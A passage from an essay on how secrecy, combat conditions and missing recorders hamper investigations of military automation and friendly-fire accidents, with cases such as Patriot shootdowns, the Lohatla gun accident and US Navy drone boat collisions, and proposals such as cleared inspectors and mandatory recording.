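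Privilege protects what a witness said, but it need not stop anyone from sharing a technical fault. The most damaging failure to share information before White's death probably had little to do with testimony. Riggs quotes an internal Army review which found that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had told the units in Kuwait. The review concluded that sharing this experience could have reduced the problem. White's father said that the Navy's pilots had not been warned about it either.

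Legal inquiries can also delay safety lessons. The British *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* lists a 2003 case in which one British tank fired on another, killing two soldiers. The board of inquiry could not start until the military police had finished, more than a year later. Another board, looking into an American attack on a British vehicle, waited for the American report. Civil investigators, by contrast, should send a preliminary report within 30 days.

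Secrecy can also make people doubt that anyone is learning from an accident. After the Gettysburg shootdown, accounts by the aircrew appeared on social media. The Navy's investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat. The admiral who oversaw the investigation did recommend sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands, but the public version omits many of the report's conclusions, which makes it less useful to allied navies.

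### A South African gun and American drone boats

On October 12, 2007, eight South African anti-aircraft guns stood 20 metres apart on a firing range at Lohatla. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When it started firing again, it swung to the left and shot along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

Early reports suggested a software fault, because a computer could control the gun and keep it within set limits. But the defence minister said that the guns were in manual mode that day, with their barrels clamped in position (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). A military board of inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure in the linkage to the gearbox that turns the gun. It found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and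 that the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

The board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence as causes. Richard Young, a defence technology executive quoted in *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), disagreed about negligence. He argued that physical end-stops should have kept the gun within its permitted arc and appeared to be missing. The two explanations are compatible, since a broken pin could explain why the gun swung and missing end-stops could explain why it swung so far. The government had promised to publish the results, but Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* quotes an opposition politician still asking for the full report under a later minister. Outsiders therefore could not check how the board had ruled out negligence.

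The US Navy has said even less about two drone boat accidents in the summer of 2025. In June, a boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing the captain into the water. In July, a boat made by Saronic stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat and vaulted over its deck.

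Most of the public evidence comes from a Reuters investigation, reprinted in Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and outside control software. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* adds that someone sent an "inadvertent command" before the towing accident. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

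BlackSea was making dozens of these boats a month, so other crews needed to know whether to change their procedures, their software or both. Military secrecy is a weaker excuse here than in combat, because these were tests off the American coast with no enemy present, and the collision was on video.

### Why combat gives weak evidence

Combat often destroys evidence or prevents people from collecting it. Riggs reports that none of the Patriot battalion's data recorders were working when it shot down the F/A-18, and that soldiers had often complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spares. The Defense Science Board wrote that investigators of the 2003 incidents often had "insufficient data" to determine the exact causes.

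Investigators also may not know what the enemy was doing, or even who fired. On March 1, 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later reported that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles, which Central Command had not confirmed. It was unclear who had fired even though all six airmen survived and the jets came down in a friendly country. Retraining the crews of ground-based missiles in response to the first report might have fixed the wrong system.

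On December 4, 2026, a US aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" but that the Pentagon would not call it friendly fire. A researcher who searched official records only for "friendly fire" could miss the incident. No full inquiry into either of these 2026 cases appears to be public yet.

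Errors that nobody recognises are the hardest to count. After the Patriot destroyed White's jet, the crew's screen showed that the supposed missile was gone, and they celebrated. The Navy soon noticed that a pilot was missing. If no armed force had been expecting the victim home, the launch might have been recorded as a successful interception.

Suppose the Army's target-recognition aid contributes to 1,000 strikes, 50 of them on civilian vehicles, and investigators can reach only a tenth of the sites. They would find about five mistakes. If the Army divided these by all 1,000 strikes, it would report an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate was 5%. If engineers then trained the next version on the strike records, the training data would include about 45 civilian vehicles labelled as enemy vehicles.

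Successes can be just as hard to verify. Scientists disputed how well the Patriot had worked against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but according to Hawley, the Army came out of the war so confident in the system that it relied on automatic mode without enough caution.

### Proposals that could work within secrecy

#### Sharing edited reports

The British summary of the Tornado inquiry is six pages long and contains little that would help an enemy, but it gives other armed forces specific things to check, such as whether a failed IFF triggers a cockpit warning. The Cove used the case to draw lessons for the Australian Army's new air-defence missiles. This is good evidence that short public reports reach allies, though it doesn't show that they prevent accidents.

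Allies can share more in private than in public. The British board received witness statements from American soldiers, and said that it could not have explained the loss so accurately without the US Army's help. Civil aircraft makers already have to report dangerous faults to their regulator, and suppliers should have a similar duty to warn every customer. If the maker of the South African guns had told its customers about the earlier pin failure, the army could have inspected its 48 guns before the exercise.

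#### Inspectors with clearance

The Defense Science Board's review shows that people from outside the chain of command can examine classified evidence and publish useful criticism. But the panel was temporary, included several members from defence companies, and could only give advice. It also found that the services had long known about the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem, so access to secrets was not the main obstacle to fixing it. Permanent inspectors would need the power to follow up on their recommendations and report to Congress when nobody acted on them.

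British coroners' investigations offer some evidence that a fully independent official can do this work. In 2017 an explosion in a Challenger 2 tank killed two soldiers in Wales. According to Forces News, the coroner found that the main cause was a design flaw that let the gun fire without a part that seals in hot gas. The coroner sent formal concerns to the Ministry of Defence and the supplier, and BAE Systems (2018) had to answer in a public letter. However, a coroner investigates only after a death, and would not normally examine a near miss or a strike on foreign civilians.

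#### Mandatory recording

The evidence is strongest for recording. Civil investigators depend on flight recorders, and the British board used the one from the Tornado. But the Patriot battalion also had recorders, so a rule has to require that recorders work, not only that they are installed. For example, an army could forbid automatic mode when the recorder is broken, unless a commander overrides the ban during an attack.

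A drone that destroys itself when it hits its target also destroys its recorder, so it has to transmit its data before impact. If an enemy jams the link, the control station has only the data that arrived before the jamming. If the drone can attack without a link, the missing data would include its choice of target, which investigators would most need to see.
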